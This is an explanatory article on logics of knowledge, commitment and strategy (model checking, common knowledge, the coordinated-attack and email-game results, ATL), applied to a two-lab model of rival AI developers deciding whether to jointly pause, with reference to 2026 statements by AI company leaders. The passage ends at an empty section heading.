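# Logics of knowledge, commitment and strategy, and their use for competing AI developers

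## What would a logic have to express about rival AI developers?

A formal logic is a language with exact rules for when each of its sentences is true. The simplest one in common use, propositional logic, covers plain facts and their combinations using "and", "or", "not" and "if". During the second half of the twentieth century, philosophers and computer scientists added more operators. Epistemic logic has an operator for "agent A knows that", temporal logic has operators for "always" and "at some later time", and the logics of strategy have one for "this group of agents can make sure that". Engineers use these languages mostly on hardware, communication protocols and groups of interacting programs. In a method called model checking, they describe the system as a finite graph, write the property they want as a formula, and run a program that decides whether the formula is true of the graph.

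The agents in the graph can be firms as well as machines. A firm that offers to stop if its rivals stop is saying something about its knowledge, powers, promises and interests. The logics distinguish these four things, which ordinary language combines. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies made statements close to such an offer.

### The statements of January 2026

At the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in developing larger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause, so that regulation and society could catch up. He answered "I think so," but added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. The fullest wording of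 the exchange comes from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright, which New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces.

In the same week, Hassabis shared a stage with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) dates the session to 20 January. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, and that it would take coordination. Amodei expected AI to match humans at nearly everything within a year or two, but said he would prefer the five to ten years that Hassabis forecast. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, remarked that Amodei could just slow down. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei replied that he could not, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under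 which both sides slowed. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would shrink to one between himself and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out.

Later retellings have merged the two occasions. The economics paper *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms whose race raises the risk of a shared disaster, reports that Amodei agreed with Hassabis about the pause, saying "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." It cites Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, which also attributes the words to Amodei, but as agreement to a slower pace, not to a pause. In the transcripts from the World Economic Forum, Digital Watch and A Letter a Day, Hassabis says this in answer to the moderator's closing remark that everyone should hope for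 a longer wait. Speech recognition produced at least the World Economic Forum transcript, and the summary above the Digital Watch transcript credits Amodei with the phrase. Still, three transcripts that agree are better evidence than a quotation in a news digest.

The record supports a slightly weaker claim than the usual story. Hassabis would favour a pause if everyone else joined it. Amodei would favour a slower pace, and he saw the enforcement problem as one between countries, not between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The claim worth formalising idealises both positions by assuming that each developer would rather pause than continue if its rivals pause too, but cannot ensure that they will.

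### Four kinds of statement

Chang's question stipulated that the other companies were willing to pause, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's version supposes that Hassabis *knows* every competitor would pause. A rival may be willing to pause and never do it, or may be about to pause without anybody outside the company knowing. A developer that acts on what it knows can therefore continue even though its rival would gladly have stopped. A logic for this situation needs to distinguish "A knows that B will pause" from "B will pause". It also has to let knowledge nest, since A may care whether B knows what A knows. The limiting case is common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

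Beddoes and Amodei were talking about two different abilities when they disagreed about whether he could slow down. Anthropic can slow its own work. The Los Angeles Times, in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, likewise observed in September 2026 that the leading companies could in theory slow the progress of their models at any time. Amodei denied that Anthropic could slow the frontier, which also depends on others. Hassabis's "no use unless the whole world agrees" is also a claim about what groups can do, namely that no single company or bloc can secure the outcome but everyone together can. To express this, a logic needs notation for a group of agents and for what that group can guarantee whatever the other agents do.

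An enforceable agreement involves commitment, meaning a restriction on an agent's later choices. Some commitments are unconditional. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators continuing access of the kind employees have, the Los Angeles Times reported. That commitment did not depend on what any rival did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then said that his company would follow. The slowdown that Amodei wanted between the United States and its adversaries is conditional, because each side's restraint depends on the other's. A condition can also concern the technology. In July 2026, according to Semafor, Hassabis proposed that developers share new models with an American standards body 30 days before launch, and that the leading labs might coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light. A formal language for promises must be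 able to express both kinds of condition. It must also distinguish a promise that an agent remains free to break from a restriction that removes the option.

A developer's knowledge, abilities and commitments do not settle what it has reason to do. A firm may know that pausing is safer, be able to pause, have promised nothing, and still do better by continuing. Transformer describes the executives as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer to slow down but none will do so alone. In the textbook prisoner's dilemma, however, each player does better by defecting even when the other cooperates. Hassabis's answer to Chang implies the opposite preference, since he would join if the others did. Fudenberg and Koh describe the high-risk phase of their race in the same way: a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. They call this a problem of "coordination, not competition".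 The distinction matters because good information about a rival's intentions could be enough to solve a coordination problem, but not a prisoner's dilemma, where a player who learns that the other will cooperate is still tempted to defect.

Wright doubted that the answer revealed much. It was "a pretty easy thing to say", he wrote, since nobody expects all the other players to agree soon. The same problem arises in propositional logic, where "if B pauses, then A pauses" is true whenever B does not pause. A developer whose rival never pauses therefore satisfies the sentence whatever it does or would have done. To describe A's disposition, a formula has to cover cases in which B does pause, including cases that never happen. This is a good reason to evaluate formulas on a graph of possible courses of events rather than on the actual course alone.

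### States, paths and model checking

The nodes of such a graph are *states*. Each state describes everything the model covers about the situation at one moment. An *atomic proposition* is a basic yes-or-no fact, such as "lab A has paused". A *transition* is an arrow from one state to a state that can come next. A model consists of a finite set S of states, at least one of which is marked as a starting state, a set of transitions between states, and a labelling that gives each atomic proposition the set of states where it is true. By convention, every state has at least one outgoing arrow, which loops back to the same state if nothing further happens.

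A *path* is an endless sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … in which each step follows an arrow. The temporal operators describe paths. For any formulas φ and ψ:

- X φ ("next") is true on a path if φ holds at s₁, one step later, whatever happens after that.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ holds at some position, now or later.
- G φ ("always") is true if φ holds at every position from now on.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ holds at some position and φ holds at every position before it.

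The last definition requires ψ to come true at some point, whereas the everyday word "until" is vague about this. If B never pauses and A works forever, "Lab A keeps working until lab B pauses" may seem true in English, but it is false with U. G and F can each be defined from the other using negation. For example, G φ means the same as ¬F ¬φ, "it is never the case that φ fails".

Several arrows can leave one state, so many paths can start there. A formula about paths therefore becomes a claim about a state only with "on every path from here" or "on some path from here" in front of it. Model checking uses an algorithm to decide whether a given formula is true in a given finite model, usually at its starting states. It covers all the runs of that model and no other model. A simulation tries some of a model's runs, while a proof shows that a statement follows from axioms and therefore holds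 in every model that satisfies them.

The answer is therefore only as reliable as the graph. If the modeller has left out a rival, or a way of continuing in secret, the program's answer will be correct for the graph but may be wrong for the real situation.

### The two-lab model

A small model is enough to show how the logics differ. Two labs, A and B, each choose once, at the same time, whether to pause or continue. Before they choose, danger either holds or does not, where danger means that further development carries a serious risk of disaster for both. Only A sees which is the case. Afterwards both labs see both choices, but B still cannot observe the danger directly.

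The model has two starting states, *d* with danger and *n* without. From each, A's and B's choices lead to one of four outcomes, making ten states in all. In the table, the capital letters in a state's name give A's choice and then B's, with P for pause and C for continue. Each outcome state loops to itself.

| State | A's choice | B's choice | True propositions | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
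| d | none yet | none yet | danger | – | – |
| dPP | pause | pause | danger, paused_A, paused_B | 3 | 3 |
| dPC | pause | continue | danger, paused_A, exposed, behind_A | 0 | 2 |
| dCP | continue | pause | danger, paused_B, exposed, behind_B | 2 | 0 |
| dCC | continue | continue | danger, exposed | 1 | 1 |
| n | none yet | none yet | none | – | – |
| nPP | pause | pause | paused_A, paused_B | 2 | 2 |
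| nPC | pause | continue | paused_A, behind_A | 0 | 4 |
| nCP | continue | pause | paused_B, behind_B | 4 | 0 |
| nCC | continue | continue | none | 3 | 3 |

The model has six atomic propositions. *Danger* is true in the five states whose names begin with d. *Paused_A* and *paused_B* are true once the named lab has paused. *Exposed* means that danger holds and at least one lab has continued. *Behind_A* means that A has paused while B has continued, and *behind_B* means the reverse. *Exposed* needs its own labelling because "danger, and not both labs have paused" is already true at d, where neither lab has chosen anything. None of the six propositions is true at n or nCC, but these are still different states because different things can happen next.

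The payoffs are expected values. Under danger, each payoff already averages over whether disaster follows, so B cannot work out from its payoff whether danger held. The numbers are illustrative, not estimated from data, and the model assigns no probability to danger.

The numbers do set an order of preference. Under danger, a lab whose rival pauses gets 3 by pausing and 2 by continuing, and a lab whose rival continues gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. Each lab therefore does best by matching its rival, and both prefer the joint pause to any other outcome, which fits Hassabis's answer. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma only if the lone continuer's payoff were above 3. Without danger, continuing is better whatever the rival does (4 against 2 if the rival pauses, 3 against 0 if it continues), and both labs do better if both continue than if both pause. A knows whether there is danger,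 but B does not, and B cannot infer it from A's choice because it sees that choice only after making its own.

The model is cruder than the proposals of 2026. It lets a lab only pause or continue, with no slower speed in between. Altman, however, has said that "pacing" does not mean stopping, and Amodei ranked a full pause as the hardest agreement to reach, harder than a speed limit on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves. The model also has no second round in which a lab could respond to what it has seen, and it has only two players, while Hassabis's condition covers the whole world. Those players need not be companies, though. Fudenberg and Koh note that their own two-firm race may also describe states such as the United States and China, and Amodei says an enforceable agreement between those two is hard to get.

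A program can still check a property such as "on every path, G ¬exposed", which means that no state of exposure ever occurs, whatever the labs choose. The program marks the states where exposed is true, namely dPC, dCP and dCC, and then marks every state with an arrow into a marked one, which adds d. Another pass adds nothing, since all arrows from n lead to outcomes without danger. The property therefore holds at n and fails at d, and the program can return a path such as d, dCC, dCC, … as a counterexample.

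The formula (¬paused_A) U paused_B means that B pauses at some point and A does not pause earlier. It is true on the path from d to dPP, even though A did not wait for B, because "until" constrains only the positions before B's pause and the two labs paused in the same step. It is false on the path to dCC. Representing a lab that waits to see what the other does would require a model with more than one round.

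If "every path" becomes "some path", the safety property does hold at d, because the path to dPP never reaches an exposed state. That path exists only because each lab can pause, and the labs follow it only if both do. The temporal operators can describe where the path leads, but not whose choices it depends on.

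## How is what developers know about each other written down?

The arrows in the two-lab model record only what can happen next. Epistemic logic adds a second kind of link, with a separate set for each agent. For an agent i, s ∼_i t means that i has exactly the same information in states s and t, and so cannot tell them apart. The agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every state that could, for all the agent can tell, be the actual one. The operator K_i, read "i knows that", makes this exact:

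K_i φ is true at s if and only if φ is true at every state t with s ∼_i t.

Mulhern, in *Epistemic Logic with SMCDEL*, a teaching chapter, traces this approach to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's work of 1962.

In the two-lab model, A can tell all ten states apart, so ∼_A links each state only to itself. B sees both labs' choices but not whether there is danger, so ∼_B also links d with n, dPP with nPP, and likewise for the other three pairs. K_A danger is therefore true at d, but K_B danger is false there because B cannot rule out n, where there is no danger.

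A program can check K_B danger much as it checks a temporal formula. It marks every state without danger, then every state that ∼_B links to a marked one. B knows of the danger in the states left unmarked. Here there are none, so B never knows of the danger, even after seeing A pause. A real rival might infer a good deal from A's pause, but only if it knew that A pauses when there is danger and not otherwise. Expressing such knowledge of A's strategy requires further notation.

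### Knowledge, belief and probability

Having the same information is an equivalence relation: every state is linked to itself, links run both ways, and two links in a row make a link. This gives knowledge the following properties, which logicians call S5:

- K φ → φ. Whatever an agent knows is true.
- (K φ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → K ψ. Agents draw the conclusions that follow from what they know.
- K φ → K K φ. An agent that knows something knows that it does.
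- ¬K φ → K ¬K φ. An agent that does not know something knows that it doesn't.
- If φ holds at every state of the model, then so does K φ.

Belief lacks the first property, since a lab can wrongly believe that its rival is training a model in secret. A logic of belief therefore does not require each state to link to itself, so the actual state can be missing from those the agent considers possible.

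Knowledge is also distinct from probability. K_B danger is false at d whether B gives danger a probability of 1 per cent or 99 per cent, though the difference may decide what B should do. Suppose B gives danger the probability q and expects A to pause under danger and continue otherwise. With the payoffs of the two-lab model, B's expected payoff is 3q from pausing and 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q from continuing. Pausing is therefore better when q exceeds 3/4, even if B doesn't know that there is danger.

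### What a group knows

"The labs know about the danger" could mean several things. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, arranged the possible meanings in a hierarchy. For a group G:

- E φ, *mutual knowledge*, means that every member of G knows φ.
- D φ, *distributed knowledge*, means that someone who had all the members' information would know φ. Formally, φ holds at every state that ∼_i links to the present one for every i in G.
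- C φ, *common knowledge*, means that E φ, E E φ, E E E φ and so on without end are all true. Equivalently, φ holds at every state that a chain of links can reach from the present one, whichever members the links belong to.

A group can have distributed knowledge of a fact that no single member knows. If one lab knows that its model can do a certain thing, and the other knows that any model able to do it is dangerous, the labs have distributed knowledge that the model is dangerous, even if neither knows this alone. The two-lab model is simpler, since one lab already knows everything.

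| Formula, evaluated at d | In words | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| K_A danger | A knows there is danger | true | ∼_A links d only to itself |
| K_B danger | B knows there is danger | false | B cannot exclude n |
| K_B (K_A danger ∨ K_A ¬danger) | B knows that A knows whether there is danger | true | A knows there is danger at d, and knows there is none at n |
| D danger | the labs have distributed knowledge of danger | true | both labs' relations link d only to d |
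| E danger | both labs know there is danger | false | B does not know |
| C danger | danger is common knowledge | false | one of B's links leads from d to n |

The third line can be strengthened, because it is common knowledge that A knows whether there is danger. Chains of links from d lead only to d and n, and in both states A knows whether there is danger. B's ignorance is also common knowledge, because B does not know in either state. B therefore knows to ask A, and A knows that B does not have the answer.

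### Announcements and private messages

Dynamic epistemic logic describes events that change what agents know. Mulhern traces it to Plaza's 1989 work on public announcements and credits its general form to Baltag, Moss and Solecki in 1998. A truthful public announcement of φ deletes every state where φ is false. The formula [!φ]ψ means that if φ is true now, ψ will be true after the announcement.

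If A announces at d that there is danger, the announcement removes the state n, its four outcomes, and B's link from d to n. No chain from d then reaches a state without danger, so [!danger] C danger is true at d. This single announcement turns the labs' distributed knowledge of the danger into common knowledge.

An announcement can matter even when everyone already knows its content. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with an old puzzle about muddy children. Suppose Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees only the other's. Both know that at least one child is muddy. But Alice does not know that Bob knows this, because she might be clean, in which case he would see no mud. Their father now tells them together that at least one of them is muddy, and asks each whether they can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Each then reasons that the other would have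 said yes on seeing a clean forehead, so both say yes when their father asks again. Halpern and Moses point out that telling each child the same thing in private would not have helped.

A private message from A to B has a similar defect if it might get lost. If it arrives, B knows of the danger, but A cannot tell this state from one in which the message was lost and B could not rule out n. The chain from d to n is one link longer than before, but danger is still not common knowledge.

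Common knowledge can also fail when nobody sends a message. *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information* (Farestam and Gurov, 2025) describes an AI that sees whether an alarm clock is on but not which button its owner presses. The owner knows which button was pressed but cannot see whether the alarm is on. Pressing "reset" always turns the alarm off, so both then know that it is off. But if the alarm was on, the AI cannot tell "reset" from the "on/off" button, which would have left the owner unsure. However often the owner presses "reset", they never have common knowledge that the alarm is off. An observer who sees a rival's computers go idle, but not what the rival decided, is in much the same position as this AI.

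Deleting n also assumes that the announcement is true and that B can rely on it. In the two-lab model, B has reason to doubt it. If there is no danger and a false warning makes B pause, A gets 4 by continuing, compared with 3 if both continue. B therefore needs evidence that A could not have produced if there were no danger, such as an outside evaluator's findings.

### The coordinated attack

The best-known argument about unreliable messages concerns two generals on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They start with no plan and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

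General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, and since B would not attack without the message, A will not attack yet. B sends back an acknowledgement, and it arrives too. Now A knows that B knows of the plan. But B does not know that the acknowledgement arrived, and knows that A will not attack without it, so B will not attack yet. A can acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A is in the position B was in before. Each delivery adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows".

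A cleverer exchange of messages would not help. Suppose some procedure guaranteed a joint attack after k + 1 delivered messages. Whoever sent the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if it had gone missing. Since the procedure guarantees that nobody attacks alone, the other general would then attack too, without having received it. So k messages would have been enough. Repeating the argument removes the messages one by one until none are left, but the generals do not attack without any messages.

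Halpern and Moses proved that a guaranteed simultaneous attack requires common knowledge of the attack. A general's decision depends only on what that general has observed, so a general who attacks would also attack in every state that looks the same to that general. If the procedure rules out lone attacks, the other general attacks in all of those states too, so each knows that both are attacking. The same reasoning applies in each of those states, so both generals attack in every state that a chain of links can reach, which makes the attack common knowledge. Halpern and Moses also proved that where any message may fail, a fact can be common knowledge at a given time only if it would have been common knowledge at that time had no message arrived. Together, the two results mean that the generals never attack, even on a night when every message arrives.

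The same holds for a simultaneous pause. Suppose the two labs can exchange messages before they choose, any message may fail to arrive, they continue if they hear nothing, and each insists on a guarantee that it will not pause alone. Then they never pause. Each has reason to insist, because under danger a lab that pauses alone gets 0, the worst payoff in the table. But some of these assumptions can be avoided. AI companies can publish their intentions as well as send them privately, agree in advance what to do if they hear nothing, and accept a small risk instead of requiring a guarantee.

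### Deadlines, clocks and staggered pauses

Even if developers don't have to pause at the same time, they need a channel that is sure to deliver their messages. Halpern and Moses showed that if messages can fail to arrive, no procedure can guarantee that when one general attacks, the other will *eventually* follow, except one in which neither ever attacks.

Even guaranteed delivery does not create common knowledge if nobody knows exactly when a message will arrive. For example, a message might take either no time or exactly ε seconds, and carry no timestamp. The sender must wait ε seconds to know that it has arrived. The receiver cannot tell whether the message was delayed, and so does not know when that wait ends. Each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another ε seconds, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so it is never reached. If the sender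 and receiver share a clock and the message states when it was sent, its contents become common knowledge once the longest possible delay has passed. A published agreement that both labs will pause at noon on a certain day works in this way, provided everyone concerned is sure to have read it by then.

Real clocks disagree slightly, and people take varying times to read things, so on the strict definition almost nothing new ever becomes common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, redefine it by tying each agent's knowledge to an event instead of an instant. When the sender sends a message, she knows that the receiver will know its content when he receives it, and that he will then know she knew this when she sent it, and so on. In their example, two generals use a messenger who always arrives but may take one hour or two. One general learns around noon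 whether conditions will favour an attack at sundown. Each needs at least an hour to prepare, and neither has an accurate clock. Common knowledge on the strict definition does not arise before sundown, which is too late to prepare, but the first general can safely start preparing when sending the news, and the second when receiving it.

This works because the message is either both sent and received or neither. The messenger can be slow but must be certain to arrive. Labs that need time before a pause to wind down their work can start winding down at different times, as long as the notice is certain to arrive early enough.

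### Is almost common knowledge enough?

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that a long chain of confirmations can be no better than having none, even though it seems nearly as good as common knowledge. Two players are in one of two coordination games, and only one of them learns which. Their computers then automatically confirm each other's messages until one goes missing.

The argument also applies to the two-lab model. Suppose danger has a probability of 0.49, like the corresponding state in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, and each message is lost with a small probability ε. If there is danger, A's computer sends a message, B's computer confirms it, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on.

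1. Without danger, A continues, because that is better for A whatever B does.
2. Suppose B has received nothing. Either there is no danger (probability 0.51), or there is and the first message went missing (0.49ε). Pausing would cost B 3 in the first case and gain it at most 1 in the second, so B continues.
3. Suppose A has sent its message and received no confirmation. Either the message went missing or the confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely, with a probability of 1/(2 − ε), and in that case B continues. Under danger, a lab does better by pausing only if its rival pauses with a probability above one half. A therefore continues.
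4. Suppose B has received one message, but no reply to its own confirmation. It is now slightly more likely than not that A is in the position just described, so B continues.

The same step applies however many messages the labs exchange. Both may know of the danger, and each may know that the other knows, and so on through many levels, yet neither pauses.

The result depends on the payoffs, and the two-lab model is at the boundary. If a lab that paused alone under danger got 0.5 instead of 0, pausing would be its better choice whenever the probability of its rival pausing was above one third. The third step would then fail, and the labs could coordinate by having A pause whenever it sees danger and B pause when it hears of the danger.

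Fewer confirmations can also help. Suppose A sends one message and nobody confirms it. A then believes with probability 1 − ε that B has received it, which is enough for A to pause, and B pauses on receiving it. A pauses alone with probability ε. Automatic confirmations make things worse because a message is eventually lost, and whoever is left waiting for a reply must take seriously the possibility that the rival never received the previous message.

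Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a measure that separates these cases. A fact is *common p-belief* if every agent gives it a probability of at least p, every agent gives a probability of at least p to all of them doing so, and so on at each further level (Kajii and Morris, 1997, *Common p-Belief*). Equivalently, an event has occurred that everyone believes with probability at least p whenever it occurs, and that leads everyone to believe the fact with probability at least p. With one unconfirmed message, the message's arrival is such an event. B is certain of it and A believes it with probability 1 − ε, so danger becomes common (1 − ε)-belief. In the email game, danger never becomes common p-belief for any p of one half or more, for the same reason that A keeps continuing in the third step.

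The definition of common p-belief has to concern what everyone believes about *everyone*. A weaker version follows chains of individuals: A believes with probability p that B believes with probability p that A does, and so on. The two versions are equivalent for certainty but not for lower probabilities, because someone can believe each of two claims with probability p without believing with probability p that both are true. *Approximate Common Knowledge Revisited* (Morris, 1996) shows that the difference can be large: for any r and p with 1/2 < r ≤ p < 1, there are events that almost always satisfy the individual version at level p but never become common r-belief.

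For a pause, the design of the channel therefore matters more than the number of assurances. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can then coordinate on the riskier but better outcome if messages fail rarely enough, given the payoffs. The American standards body that Hassabis proposed might conceivably be such a mediator. Meetings between only some of the developers are less promising. According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's result still holds when the timing is more realistic, and when there are more than two players who meet publicly but never all together.

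### Agents who know every consequence

S5 agents reason far better than people or companies. They draw every inference and know whatever holds throughout the model, so they know all the logical consequences of what they know. Logicians call this problem *logical omniscience*. An S5 agent that knew the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win. A lab would know of a danger as soon as its test results implied one, even if nobody had read them. The fourth S5 property is just as unrealistic, because a lab that has never thought of a danger does not know that it is ignorant of it.

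This matters more for positive results than for impossibility proofs. Halpern and Moses accept that, under their definition, agents may know things that they are unaware of or lack the computing power to derive. They use it for impossibility proofs because if agents with unlimited powers of inference cannot guarantee a joint attack, agents with the same information and weaker powers cannot either. Positive results, however, may not hold for weaker agents. For example, danger becomes common knowledge after A's announcement only if both labs understand what the announcement implies and each is sure that the other does. For a real company, K_A danger is best read as "A's evidence establishes that there is danger", whether or not anyone at A has noticed. Halpern and Moses mention a stricter definition, which counts only facts stored explicitly in an agent's memory.

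### What a public signature makes known

The idea of common knowledge entered the public debate about AI in July 2026, with the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. One version of its page lists 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

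The muddy children puzzle shows why this can be a sensible reason even if the statement told the signatories nothing new. Researchers at each company may already have thought that coordination might become necessary, without knowing how many of their rivals agreed or whether those rivals knew their view. A public list of signatories removes much of this uncertainty at once, which a private survey within each company would not do. Since some people will not have seen the list, common p-belief describes the result better than strict common knowledge.

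The list, however, makes public only that certain people signed certain words. In the language of announcements, publishing it deletes the states where they did not sign and keeps all those where they did, whatever their reasons. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* gives examples of their varied reasons. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. A reader therefore cannot infer from a signature that the signatory favours slowing down.

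A reader can infer even less about what the companies will do, because the statement does not call for a pause and its signatories commented in a personal capacity. A developer that has read every name still cannot rule out a state in which all its rivals continue.

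## How is what a developer can bring about written down and checked?

Logics of strategy describe a developer's power to prevent a danger, which it may lack even if it knows about the danger. The standard versions simplify knowledge by assuming that every agent always sees the whole state. In the two-lab model, this means that B, like A, sees whether there is danger. Neither lab sees the other's choice before making its own, because that choice is not yet part of the state.

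The arrows of the graph need more detail too. An arrow from d to dPC records that dPC can come next, but not that this happens when A pauses and B continues. A *concurrent game structure* adds this information. Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, a set of teaching materials, give it the following parts:

- a finite set of agents;
- states and a labelling, as before;
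- for each agent i and state q, a set Act(i, q) of actions open to i at q;
- a transition function o, which gives exactly one next state for each state and each combination of the agents' actions.

In the two-lab model, Act(A, d) contains pausing and continuing, and o(d, pause, continue) = dPC.

A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's action at every state. Under perfect recall, it gives an action for every history, the sequence of states so far. If only some agents fix their strategies, several paths are usually still possible, but only one is left once all of them do.

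### Coalition Logic and ATL

Pauly's Coalition Logic, from 2001, covers a single step. Its formula [C]φ is true at a state if the members of coalition C have a joint action after which φ holds, whatever the other agents do. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced, extends this to any number of steps. An ATL formula has one of these forms, where p is an atomic proposition:

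φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U φ)

The new operator has the same truth condition in each case. For a temporal property γ:

⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ is true at q if and only if the members of C have strategies such that γ is true on every path from q that can result when they follow them.

The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F φ is short for ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(true U φ), and [C]φ means the same as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ. If C is empty, nobody's strategy is fixed, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩γ means that γ is true on every path. The safety property "on every path, G ¬exposed" is written ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬exposed in ATL. If C contains all the agents, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ means that γ is true on some path. With other choices of C, ATL can also describe what some of the agents can do.

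| Formula, evaluated at d | In words | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X paused_A | A can pause | true | nothing B does can stop it |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ¬exposed | A alone can avoid the hazard | false | if A pauses, B may still continue |
| ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩X ¬exposed | the labs together can avoid the hazard | true | both pause |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ¬behind_A | A alone can avoid falling behind | true | A continues |
| ⟨⟨B⟩⟩X ¬behind_B | B alone can avoid falling behind | true | B continues |

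In the first two lines, a developer can slow its own work but cannot remove the danger, which reflects the disagreement between Beddoes and Amodei in Davos. The last three lines show the labs' difficulty, which is that each can keep from falling behind without help, but only by continuing, and this exposes both labs to a hazard that they can avoid only together.

An agent that cannot bring about an outcome alone may still be able to block one. In Jamroga and Penczek's running example, two equally strong robots push a carriage round a track with three positions. The carriage moves only if one robot pushes while the other waits. Neither robot can make sure the carriage ever reaches position 1, but if the carriage starts at position 0, either robot can prevent it from ever getting there. In the two-lab model, B can block a safe outcome, since ⟨⟨B⟩⟩X exposed is true at d.

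However, A may be unable to guarantee something even when B cannot guarantee the opposite. The formula *matched* stands for "paused_A if and only if paused_B". Under danger, each lab does best by matching its rival. But the labs choose at the same moment, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X matched is false at d, because whichever action A chooses, B might choose the other one. ⟨⟨B⟩⟩X ¬matched is also false there, because A might choose the same action as B.

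ATL allows only one temporal operator after each ⟨⟨C⟩⟩. Its extension ATL* allows any combination of them, so it can describe a more complicated goal for a single strategy. Jamroga and Penczek explain that an ATL formula has the same truth value whether agents remember the whole history or see only the current state, but an ATL* formula may not.

### Working backwards from a safe stop

Suppose a safe stop requires both labs to pause for two consecutive rounds, perhaps because work already under way takes time to wind down. The states 0, 1 and 2 count the rounds of joint pausing so far. If both labs pause, the model moves from 0 to 1, moves from 1 to 2, or stays at 2. If either lab continues, the model returns to 0. The proposition *stopped* is true only at 2.

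To check ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F stopped, a program doesn't need to go through all of C's strategies. It relies on an equivalence:

⟨⟨C⟩⟩F φ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F φ

A coalition can eventually reach φ if φ already holds, or if the coalition can force a step to a state from which it can reach φ. The program therefore works backwards using a function pre(C, Q). For a coalition C and a set of states Q, this function returns every state where C has a joint action that leads into Q whatever the other agents do.

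1. Start with the states where stopped is true, which gives {2}.
2. Add every state in pre(C, Q), where Q is the set so far.
3. Repeat until the set stops growing. The formula is true at exactly the states in the final set.

| Pass | Set for A and B together | Set for A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {2} | {2} |
| After one pass | {2, 1} | {2} |
| After two passes | {2, 1, 0} | – |

For both labs together, the first pass adds state 1, since they can pause there and reach 2. The second adds state 0, since they can pause there and reach 1. The set now contains every state, so the labs can complete a safe stop from any of them. The passes also give the strategy, which is to pause at 0 and at 1, and the number of rounds still needed from each state, which is the number of the pass that added it. For A alone, no pass adds a state, because A can pause at state 1 but B may continue and send the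 count back to 0.

The procedure for "always" runs in the opposite direction, using the equivalence ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G φ ↔ φ ∧ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G φ. The program starts with all the states where φ holds and keeps removing any state from which C cannot force the next state to stay in the set. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G stopped, it starts with {2} and removes 2 because B can always restart, so A alone cannot keep a stop in place even after both labs have achieved one. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G ¬stopped, it starts with {0, 1} and removes nothing, since A can prevent a stop forever by continuing in every round, and so can B.

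For longer formulas, the program starts with the innermost part. In ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩F ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩G stopped, it first finds the states from which the labs can keep the stop in place (only state 2), and then the states from which they can reach state 2 (all three). The running time is proportional to the number of transitions and to the length of the formula.

The same three states show why memory matters in ATL*. Suppose the labs want the stop to be complete after exactly three rounds, no sooner:

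⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩(X X ¬stopped ∧ X X X stopped)

From state 0, at least one lab must continue in the first round and both must pause in the next two. The first and second rounds both begin at state 0, so a strategy that depends only on the current state gives the same actions in both. The formula is therefore true at state 0 if the labs have perfect recall and false if they have no memory.

### Strategies with names

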